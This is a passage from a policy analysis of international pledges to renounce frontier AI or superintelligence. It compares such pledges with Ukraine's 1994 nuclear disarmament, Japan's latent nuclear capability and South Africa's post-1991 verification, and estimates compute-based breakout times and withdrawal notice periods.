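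### A coalition of middle powers

The middle powers could instead renounce superintelligence and press the superpowers to follow. One proposed agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would adopt a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would jointly escalate from stronger export controls to sanctions, then to a full embargo. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence.

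This reverses the order in MIRI's draft, where Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the first members of the council that governs the agreement. The middle powers would not have to wait for those two countries. They would give up their chance, which may be small, of building frontier AI together in exchange for a chance to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

The agreement's obvious weakness is that its members would have much less power than the states they want to restrain. Some middle powers control essential steps in chip-making, but the agreement's thresholds are based on wealth and population, and a coalition could meet them without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Those three would be far more useful members than several larger economies. They would also face heavy American pressure, and Taiwan and South Korea would be risking their own defence.

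The United States could offer one member cheap access to its models, threaten another with tariffs, and leave each to judge whether the others would resist. Collective sanctions would spread the cost of retaliation, and penalties for leaving would help, but a government that doubted the danger would still be tempted by a good offer. A superpower that expected to build superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses to get there first.

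A coalition that included both superpowers would have far more leverage over states that stayed out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that the coalition offer newcomers technical help and supervised use of its computing clusters. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and members would refuse to buy their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, because even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a rival programme. A state that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters. This is much stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice to withdraw.

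Withholding new chips does not affect chips already delivered. If 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, that is about 3 million H100-equivalents. A state or group of states with 1% of these could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months at 40% utilisation. The MIRI team therefore considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join. It expects chips elsewhere to wear out or become obsolete, but that takes years.

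Sanctions might not stop a government that believed it was close to superintelligence. Barnett writes that a restraint regime may in extreme cases need military force to disrupt AI development, and that leaders might be unwilling to use it. He thinks leaders worried enough to limit their own AI programmes would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That is plausible for the United States and China acting together, but a middle-power coalition would have to threaten force against one or both of these nuclear-armed states.

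## Ukraine in 1994: giving up weapons for promises of protection

A state may want protection more than chips or money in return for giving up a dangerous technology. Ukraine is the best-known case of such an exchange. Between late 1991 and 1996 it sent every nuclear warhead on its territory to Russia and received reactor fuel, money and written promises about its security in return. Russia broke those promises in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

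### Weapons that Ukraine held but could not easily use

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by one of the American negotiators, lists 176 long-range missiles able to carry a total of 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers, and about 1,900 strategic warheads in all, considerably more than Britain, France and China had together. Ukraine also inherited about 2,500 tactical warheads, for shorter-range use.

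Both governments said that launching a missile required orders from both Russian rocket headquarters and the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to get around this requirement. In autumn 1993, they also learned from a casual conversation that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the bunkers that held spare missile warheads and the charges for cruise missiles. However, Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in those bunkers.

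Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day with senior missile officers working out what an independent nuclear force would need. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and Ukraine had neither a test site nor the Soviet test data it needed to check whether ageing ones still worked. It would also have needed its own supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. The force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government accepted that it had to give up the weapons, but it did not publish the review, perhaps because publication would have weakened its bargaining position.

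### Warheads for fuel

All the tactical weapons had left Ukraine by May 1992, apart from any with the disputed Black Sea Fleet. That month Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to START I, the 1991 treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic weapons. Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state "in the shortest possible time". President Leonid Kravchuk promised in an accompanying letter to eliminate all the strategic weapons in Ukraine within seven years.

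Agreeing on the terms took much longer. A deal with Russia in September 1993 collapsed almost immediately. In November Ukraine's parliament ratified START I with conditions, including that Ukraine would have to eliminate only 42% of the warheads. The United States then became fully involved in the talks, and on 14 January 1994 the three presidents signed *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

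Ukraine agreed to send all the strategic warheads to Russia. In exchange for the highly enriched uranium in them, Russia would supply fuel rods for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States would give at least $175 million towards dismantling missiles, silos and bombers. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel shipments.

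Two promises were too awkward to publish, so the presidents put them in private letters. Kravchuk promised that Ukraine would give up its last warhead by 1 June 1996, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons. Officials later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's debt as compensation.

This part of the bargain worked well, and its structure probably helped. Warheads and fuel moved on matching monthly schedules, so either side could stop if the other did, and neither risked much on any one shipment. Ukrainian experts could also watch Russia take the warheads apart. When a dispute over the debt threatened to delay the final transfers in May 1996, the two governments settled it, and the last two trains left on 31 May. Nobody could deliver the security promises in instalments, so Ukraine would find out how much protection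 they gave only after it had handed over all the warheads.

### Why "assurance" and not "guarantee"

Ukraine wanted a treaty that guaranteed its security, and proposed one in July 1993. American officials strongly resisted, and neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker had also feared that other former Soviet states would ask for the same thing. He relented when an adviser suggested restating promises the United States had already made to other countries, which would create no new obligations.

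American officials chose "assurance" over "guarantee" because, to them, "guarantee" implied the kind of commitment they gave NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American delegation stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the Trilateral Statement meant "assurance". The other two delegations agreed. "We wanted nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment," Pifer recalled to Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*.

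On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. The official text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), contains six commitments.

| What the three states promised | What happened later |
|---|---|
| To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders" | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
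| To "refrain from the threat or use of force", with an exception for self-defence | Russia used force in both years |
| To refrain from "economic coercion" | Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border in 2013 to discourage a trade deal with the European Union |
| To seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Russia threatened nuclear use, and has a veto on the Council |
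| Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state | All three have kept this promise |
| To "consult" if a question arose about the commitments | Russia stayed away in 2014 |

None of these clauses obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. Britain and the United States promised mainly to restrain themselves, which was easy because neither wanted to attack, so the promise that mattered was Russia's. France and China gave separate assurances, which meant Ukraine had promises from all five permanent members of the Security Council, but a promise from one of them to help defend it would have been worth more.

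### How the signatories explained themselves

Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014. President Vladimir Putin argued that the overthrow of Ukraine's government was a revolution that had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons, though its text plainly contains others. Lavrov also declined to attend a consultation in Paris, according to Averre.

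Britain and the United States accused Russia of breaking the memorandum and imposed sanctions, but they did not regard it as a promise to fight. Pifer told Averre that Ukrainian negotiators had asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, and that the Americans had ruled out sending troops but "said we will do things". They never discussed what those things would be, because they trusted Yeltsin to accept Ukraine's borders.

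In February 2022 Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations under the memorandum and warned that Ukraine might otherwise question the whole 1994 settlement. Russia invaded five days later. Putin claimed self-defence, which the memorandum allows as an exception, but 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion as aggression. Britain and the United States sent large quantities of weapons but no troops to fight. This was far more help than the memorandum required, since it gave Ukraine no right to weapons.

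### Could Ukraine have kept a deterrent?

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, the political scientist Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He wrote that Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no other country, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee. In his view, only nuclear weapons would reliably deter a Russian attempt at reconquest. He was right about the guarantee, but he also predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons "come what may", and it gave them up within three years.

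Steven Miller of Harvard argued against a Ukrainian bomb that summer. He accepted that the arguments for one were serious, but thought that trying to acquire it would bring new dangers, including a worse confrontation with Russia. Pifer adds that much of the infrastructure for maintaining the weapons was in Russia, and that NATO and the European Union would probably have kept their distance from a nuclear Ukraine. After giving up the weapons, Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid in the late 1990s.

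Later archival research by Sinovets and Budjeryn found that American leaders assumed Ukraine wanted a deterrent against Russia, whereas Ukraine had come to claim that it rightfully owned the weapons. Ownership mattered because it supported Ukraine's demand for payment and its standing as an equal successor to the Soviet Union. Budjeryn's *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016) condemns Russia's breach but calls the popular story of a disarmed and cheated Ukraine "facile".

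Ukraine probably could have built a usable nuclear force, but it would have needed several years and a great deal of money it did not have. Those years would have been the risky time, because Russia and the United States both opposed the idea. Nobody can know whether the finished force would have deterred an invasion in 2014 or 2022.

Conventional defence was another option. *Barry Posen's 1994 defense concept for Ukraine*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, describes a plan for a fighting retreat in the east and a firm defence west of the Dnipro river. Posen thought this could inflict very heavy losses on an attacker but would eventually fail unless other countries supplied fuel, weapons and ammunition. Ukraine has depended on such supplies since 2022.

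Ukraine's experience is mildly encouraging for states whose ability to develop frontier AI is in doubt, because Ukraine received compensation for giving up weapons it might never have been able to use.

### The argument over a new guarantee

Ukraine is negotiating over protection again. On 19 November 2026 Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said in Berlin that Russia was comfortable with a guarantee "based on Article 5", NATO's mutual-defence clause, as DeCamp reports in *Kushner Claims Russia Is ‘Comfortable’ With Ukraine Getting NATO-Style Security Guarantees* (2026). A Russian deputy foreign minister then rejected any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine, according to DeCamp's *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026).

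The American offer would go to Congress, which would make it more solid than the assurances of 1994. But h.ua's *Гарантії безпеки для України* (2026) reports that Russia would also have to approve the guarantee, and that Trump would have to conclude that it served American interests and was unlikely to be triggered. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, warned that this process could delay or prevent protection. Zoria (2026), in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, reports that Kyiv has not yet seen a written commitment.

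Western opinion is divided on whether the offer is serious. In *The Disconnect in Kushner's "Article 5-Like" Security Offer for Ukraine* (2026), Fried, a former American ambassador, writes that the outline could work but that the administration's actions are undermining it. Trump's envoys did not brief the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the talks until 1 December, according to Global Rift's *Congress Gets Its First Real Look at Trump's Ukraine Deal* (2026).

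On 5 December, the memorandum's anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia had done everything it had promised not to do (Ukrinform, *МЗС - у річницю Будапештського меморандуму*, 2026). Bill Clinton wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had every right to expect the other signatories to keep theirs (NV, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026). Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre that any new arrangement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". Even NATO's Article 5 is not that specific, since it lets each ally decide how to respond.

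### What protection would mean for a state without frontier AI

No government has offered protection in return for renouncing frontier AI, so the following analysis is based on an analogy with Ukraine, not on anyone's plan.

An AI pledge would have one advantage over Ukraine's bargain. Once Ukraine had given up its warheads, it had nothing more to withhold. Refraining from training is a continuing concession, so a state could threaten to end it if its partners broke their word. But the threat weakens as the leader pulls ahead, and for the same reason a leader may stop paying cash in Stafford and Trager's model.

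Defence against AI-enabled cyberattack would be the easiest kind of protection to deliver. An ally's cyber agency or a leading AI company could use the best available model to search the state's software for flaws, and help repair them. The state could check every month that the work was being done. Without such help it might have to rely on open-weight models, which lag behind closed ones in cyber tasks. But the defender would need deep access to the state's networks, and could use that access to spy on them or shut them down.

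A promise to retaliate after a cyberattack would be worth less. Russian soldiers in Crimea wore no insignia, and Putin at first denied that they were his. The source of a cyberattack is even easier to hide, so a reluctant protector could always call the evidence inconclusive. Once the leader was far ahead, the state would keep its repaired software but could not insist on the next round of repairs. It would have to hope that the leader still saw insecure networks abroad as a danger to its own.

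Guaranteed access to models would require promises from both the developer and the government that can block its exports. Like the fuel rods, access could be supplied continuously in exchange for continued restraint. The agreement would have to specify the quality of the models, because otherwise a supplier could offer an old one and keep better ones for customers at home. A rule that the state gets each new model on the day of its public release would be fairly easy to check, but it would not cover models that a company never releases.

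The recipient's bargaining position would weaken as it came to depend on the supplier's models. Access to both American and Chinese models would help while the two countries competed. A copy of the weights in the recipient's own data centre would be a firmer guarantee, because it would keep working if the supplier broke its promise, but it would soon be outdated and the supplier would worry about theft.

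A promise not to use AI for coercion is the closest equivalent to the Budapest Memorandum, and the weakest of these offers. Only the leading state could keep it, and the recipient has most reason to fear that state. Coercion is also hard to define. The leading state might threaten to cut off a model that hospitals rely on, or flood an election with persuasive messages, and deny that either was linked to a political demand.

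Once the leader was far ahead, the recipient could enforce such a promise only if it controlled something the leader still needed, such as a step in chip-making, or if a rival AI power was willing to retaliate on its behalf. The treaty could also penalize a breach by the leader by automatically freeing the recipient to resume training, but this would help only if the recipient still had the necessary chips and engineers.

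## Japan: keeping the capacity to build what it has renounced

Japan has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, yet it enriches uranium, owns tonnes of separated plutonium and builds its own space rockets. It therefore has latent capability, the means to build a renounced technology without having built it. Japan could reverse its decision if its ally, the United States, failed to protect it, and other governments know this. Ukraine lacked that option when Russia broke its promises, because it had no warheads left and no quick way to make new ones. A state that renounced frontier AI would probably resemble Japan more than Ukraine, because it would still have engineers, data and ordinary data centres.

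### What Japan promised

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let anyone bring them into the country. The lower house endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971. They are policy rather than law, so a later cabinet can reinterpret them.

Meanwhile, the government was secretly studying whether to build nuclear weapons. Between 1967 and 1970, academics working for the cabinet's intelligence office concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily. They advised against it because a real deterrent would cost a great deal, alarm other countries and still leave Japan's crowded cities vulnerable to attack. A 1969 Foreign Ministry paper recommended doing without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. Japanese newspapers revealed both the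 study and the paper in 1994.

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Some conservatives in the ruling party did not want to give up the option of building a bomb for good, and the nuclear industry wanted inspections no more intrusive than western Europe's. Ratification made Japan's promise not to build a bomb legally binding but let it keep its nuclear technology, subject to inspection.

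A secret Cold War agreement with the United States weakened Japan's ban on bringing in nuclear weapons. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a hostile column from China's state news agency, points out that a Japanese Foreign Ministry panel found the agreement, which let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports under certain conditions. An AI pledge could have a similar weakness in its second half, the promise not to let others develop frontier AI on the state's territory. The request for an exception might well come from the state's protector, which would be hard to refuse.

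### What Japan kept

Japan's main nuclear fuel plants are at Rokkasho, in the far north of its largest island. One of them, a centrifuge plant, has enriched uranium for power stations since 1992. NTI, an American non-proliferation group, considers centrifuge plants especially easy to adapt to making uranium for weapons.

The other plant is for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Construction began in 1993, and in 2024 the owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. At full capacity it would separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year.

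Japan already has plenty of plutonium, mostly from used fuel that it sent to Britain and France for reprocessing. The table gives the official figures for the end of 2025, from *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

| Location | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Reprocessing facilities in Japan | 3.8 |
| Fuel fabrication facilities in Japan | 3.9 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2.2 |
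| **Total in Japan** | **9.9** |
| France | 12.8 |
| United Kingdom | 21.7 |
| **Total** | **44.4** |

In planning its inspections, the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, so the plutonium in Japan could make more than 1,200 bombs. The amount in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes in 2025 because a shipment of reactor fuel arrived from France. Japan separated no new plutonium that year and used none. The IAEA found no sign that any nuclear material in the country had been diverted from peaceful use.

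Even with full inspection, some uncertainty remains. The 2025 accounts for the reprocessing facilities list 3.2 kilograms of plutonium as "unaccounted for", although the facilities recovered none that year. Such differences can come from measurement error or from powder and liquid sticking to equipment. If Rokkasho separated 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Outsiders also get less detail than they once did. Matsukubo, in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, written for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, objects that since 2022 the published figures have combined the holdings of two operators instead of listing each facility.

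Japan also has solid-fuel rockets, such as the Epsilon, which launches satellites. Solid fuel suits missiles because a crew can store the rocket fully fuelled and fire it at short notice. Turning such a rocket into a weapon would still require a warhead small enough for it to carry and a vehicle to bring the warhead back through the atmosphere on target.

### Hedging or energy policy?

The security scholar Ariel Levite defined nuclear hedging in 2002 as a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to build nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. Under this definition, a state that has the capacity but no such strategy is not hedging.

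The Foreign Ministry paper of 1969 is good evidence that some officials wanted Japan to keep the ability to build nuclear weapons. Politicians have occasionally made the case in public. Shigeru Ishiba, who became prime minister in 2024, argued in 2011 that keeping nuclear power stations preserved Japan's ability to make a warhead quickly, and that this was a kind of deterrent. Statistical work also suggests that energy needs alone may not explain Japan's nuclear programme. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) found that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drove states to acquire enrichment or reprocessing, while energy needs generally did not.

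But that is an average across many countries, and Japan has an unusually strong energy case because it imports nearly all its fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission argues that demand for uranium will rise while few countries can enrich it. It estimates that 1,000 kilograms of used fuel can yield about 100 kilograms of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel and 130 kilograms of reprocessed uranium fuel. The plutonium piled up partly because Japan's plans for using it failed. Japan abandoned Monju, its main experimental plutonium-fuelled reactor, in 2016 after decades of trouble, and conventional reactors have used far less of the mixed fuel than planned.

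Local politics is another reason Japan has not abandoned Rokkasho. The owner has promised to remove the used fuel stored there if reprocessing becomes impossible, and the power companies have nowhere else to put it. Official policy since 2018 has been to reduce the plutonium stockpile, but NEI Magazine's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025) reports that doing so depends on finishing the Rokkasho plants.

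The location of the plutonium also suggests that Japan was not purely hedging. More than three quarters of it is in Britain and France, which could refuse to return it in a crisis. A government whose main aim was a quick bomb would hardly have left it there. Most likely, Japan built its fuel industry for energy, and some officials valued the military option that came with it and did nothing to discourage the impression that Japan was keeping that option open. This distinction offers Japan's neighbours limited reassurance, because the plutonium would be just as useful to a later government with different intentions.

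### The argument over the principles in 2026

Japan plans to revise its three main security documents by the end of the year. According to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a report by the Jiji Press news agency, the government is considering keeping all three principles but adding an emergency exception to the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. The idea goes back to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that a government might have to allow a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons if Japan's security depended on it. Later governments, including that of the current prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, have kept to Okada's position, according to the Nagasaki broadcaster NCC.

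American plans have made the question more practical. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), citing the Mainichi newspaper, reports that the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile that it expects to deploy on submarines after 2032, and that those submarines could call at the naval base in Yokosuka. Before she took office, Takaichi wanted to revise the ban. In October she told parliament that her government was upholding the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

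The public is less willing to change the principles, with nearly 80% in favour of keeping them in an August poll cited by China News Service. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that an expert panel is expected to favour keeping them too, while noting that some people want to discuss the ban on bringing weapons in, and that the government hopes to finish the revision on 18 December. CCTV also reported that the ruling party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on 6 December that an explicit exception was still possible.

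The proposal concerns American weapons and leaves the bans on possession and production in place, so Lu goes well beyond it in calling the change a first step towards a Japanese bomb. Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, raised a more modest worry when he told NCC that exceptions gain strength once they exist. Japan would remain bound by the treaty regardless of how the documents are worded. But small changes in wording can weaken a pledge that depends on cabinet policy, so a partner in an AI agreement would want the important limits in the treaty itself.

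### What latent capability gets a state

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of every known enrichment and reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. It lists 241 plants in 31 countries. Only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons, so latent capability is much more common than the bomb. But 22 of the 31 countries in the dataset built at least one plant with a military purpose, and 21 built one in secret.

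They then asked whether latent states attract fewer military disputes. In data on pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, with other factors held at their averages, latent states were nearly 40% less likely to be targeted in a given year. The result held after they accounted for active weapons programmes. They call the evidence preliminary, and it shows only a correlation. They also define latency very broadly, counting any state with even one laboratory that can separate small amounts of plutonium.

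Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found no deterrent effect, and concluded that latency tends to invite coercion instead. Fuhrmann's later book takes a position in between. One chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out three ways an unarmed state might deter an attack: it can threaten to build a bomb in response, threaten to build one during a long war and then use it, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. The chapter accepts that all three face serious obstacles. The book also groups states by how much fissile material they could make. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 countries stopped at laboratory quantities, 10 could produce enough for at least one bomb, and another 10 acquired nuclear weapons.

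The evidence on deterrence is too mixed for a government to rely on. Iran's enrichment plants did not protect the country from attack in 2025 or 2026, and probably provoked the attacks.

Latency may be more useful in bargaining, particularly with allies. According to Whitlark and Mehta, West Germany used its nuclear potential to get better terms from the United States during the Cold War. They also report that the United States has been more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes are in the open, such as Japan after 1972. But Volpe finds in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that many states that tried to extract concessions this way failed. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he argues that bargaining works best at a "sweet spot" where a state has enough capability to make a believable threat to build a bomb, but not so much that its promise to stop is no longer believable and its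 partner has little reason to make concessions.

The same problem would arise with AI. A state with a few hundred chips could not plausibly threaten to build a frontier model, while a state with several large clusters could accept compensation for renouncing frontier development and still train a frontier model within weeks. The states best placed to bargain would have a substantial AI industry but still need months to reach the frontier.

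### How fast a state could break an AI pledge

Breakout time is how long a state would need to obtain what it has renounced after deciding to break its pledge. The table compares results from the training-time formula given earlier with estimates for nuclear weapons and construction times for data centres.

| Starting point | Time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in place | 29 days | One run of 10^26 FLOP |
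| 10,000 H100s in place | 290 days | One run of 10^26 FLOP |
| No large data centre, fastest construction so far | about 4 months | Building it |
| No large data centre, fastest plan at gigawatt scale | 12 months | Building it |
| Plutonium in unused reactor fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | Turning it into metal bomb parts |
| Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal | about 1 year | Enriching uranium for one bomb |
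| Japan, by a government estimate reported in 2006 | 3 to 5 years | Building a prototype warhead |

The nuclear estimates differ so much because they cover different amounts of work. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks assumes that the state has already designed the weapon and built the workshops. The Japanese estimate, published in the Sankei newspaper, includes that work. The times for AI have the same weakness as the IAEA's estimate, since they cover only the final training run. A state that had stopped frontier work years earlier would first need to run experiments, and its engineers would make mistakes.

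However, the state might be able to start from an open-weight model, which is a little like separated plutonium because someone has already done the most expensive part of the work. Training a model that was a few months behind the frontier for another 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days on 10,000 H100s, or about three days on 100,000. Inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they can weigh plutonium. Engineers and training data are almost as hard to control, so chips are the part of an AI programme that a pledge can realistically limit.

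The ability to buy more chips may matter more than keeping 10,000 H100s. Judging by the power OpenAI's chips drew in 2025, a new gigawatt site could hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents and would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If the site took four months to build, a state that could get the chips would reach the 10^26 threshold sooner by building it than by using its old cluster. A regime that limits existing clusters therefore needs to limit new purchases too.

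Breakout times for AI also shrink without any visible change. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a task that takes 10,000 H100s 290 days now would take them 29 days next year and about three the year after. Plutonium does not become more useful at anything like this rate. Parties to an agreement that began with a comfortable breakout time would have to keep reducing the number of permitted chips or accept less and less warning.

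### Four months' notice

An AI agreement also needs a rule for states that want to leave openly. The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes letting a state withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute, with some weaker states staying outside. In Finke's account, a member is most likely to leave if one of these outsiders obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to withdraw before the data centre is ready, so that they can stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months. Of 86 international agreements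 in an earlier study, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

The four-month notice period depends on several assumptions, which Finke states. If monitoring of chips let members see an outsider's plans earlier, they could accept a longer notice period. If construction got faster, four months would be too long. And if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because withdrawals from earlier arms treaties have caused bitter disputes. Under international law, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, except in cases such as when the parties intended to allow withdrawal or circumstances have changed fundamentally.

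This reasoning assumes that the danger comes from outside, so it protects the state that leaves. The MIRI team treats the departing state as the danger and proposes a 12-month period during which that state helps to disable its large clusters. A state that has made a one-sided pledge to forgo frontier AI has no lead to defend, so the longer period seems more appropriate for it, as long as a breach by its partners frees it from the pledge at once.

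If inspectors stayed and the cap held through Finke's four-month notice period, a departing state with 100,000 H100s would give the other members about five months' warning, because the training run that followed would take about another month.

### When latency steadies an agreement and when it undoes one

Suppose two rival states have both renounced frontier AI and each has 100,000 H100s for permitted work. One starts a forbidden run. Inspectors discover it after 30 days, and the other government takes 15 more to decide on a response. By then the cheater has its model. The other state starts its own run on day 45 and finishes on day 74, so it is 45 days behind. If it had given up its large clusters, it would also have had to build a data centre, leaving it five to fourteen months behind. Keeping the clusters preserves a latent capability that makes cheating much less attractive, because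 it shortens the lead a cheater can gain.

If both states have only 10,000 H100s, the victim still finishes 45 days after the cheater if both simply race. But the cheater's run now has about 240 days left when the victim responds, which leaves time for threats, sanctions or a negotiated return to the agreement. Latent capability is therefore most helpful when both sides have similar amounts of it and neither can use it quickly.

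Keeping the capacity to build frontier AI becomes dangerous when a short lead could be decisive. If the first state to finish might dominate the other, 45 days could be enough, and each government would have a reason to start training as soon as it suspected its rival. Chips meant to deter cheating would then make a false alarm more dangerous, and larger clusters would leave less time to check whether the alarm was real.

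Suspicion is hard to remove because permitted preparation and hedging look alike. Whitlark and Mehta warn that even states with no interest in a bomb may struggle to prove it, and that the spread of latency could start arms races in tense regions. Japan has largely escaped the treatment Iran received, although it has far more plutonium. Inspectors have broad access, and the country depends on an American alliance that a bomb would put at risk. Washington also has a reason to keep its promise of protection credible, since Japan could otherwise reconsider its renunciation. A state that renounced frontier AI while on bad terms with the leading powers could look much more threatening than an ally with the same number of chips.

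A one-sided pledge also becomes worse for both parties over time. As the leader moves ahead and training methods improve, the state's old chips become less useful as a threat to rejoin the race but more dangerous in absolute terms. A partner would have more reason to demand that the state give them up, and the state would have less to bargain with.

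## South Africa after 1991: proving that nothing was left out

Japan has let inspectors follow its nuclear material for decades. South Africa invited them to check all of its material only after it had enriched uranium for years, built bombs in secret and taken them apart. Inspectors could measure the uranium South Africa showed them, but they also had to judge whether that was all of it. A declaration is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A state that renounced frontier AI after years of work would face the same doubt about whether its list left out any chips, sites or models.

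### Six bombs and a list of uranium

South Africa's white minority government approved a nuclear deterrent in 1974. When it decided to stop in November 1989, it had six finished devices and the uranium core for a seventh. All used the simplest design, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the state arms company Armscor returned the last of the melted-down uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September, eight weeks after accession but ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

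South Africa broke no treaty promise by building the bombs, because it had not yet joined the treaty. Its safeguards agreement required it to declare what nuclear material it had, but not the material's past purpose. Its initial report, in October 1991, therefore listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium without explaining it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government feared that admitting to the bombs earlier would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

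In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, team leader Demetrius Perricos recalls that the inspectors were suspicious because South Africa had more weapons-grade material than its one research reactor could account for. He says they would have had to raise the matter themselves if the government had not confessed.

### Rebuilding fifteen years of enrichment

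About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a much larger waste stream with less. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the books should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

If a state has hidden some of the product, the right-hand side comes out too small. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the IAEA applied this test to two plants at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The pilot "Y" plant had made the uranium for the bombs, and the larger "Z" plant made fuel for power stations. Neither plant's figures balanced, and both discrepancies could mean that uranium-235 was missing.

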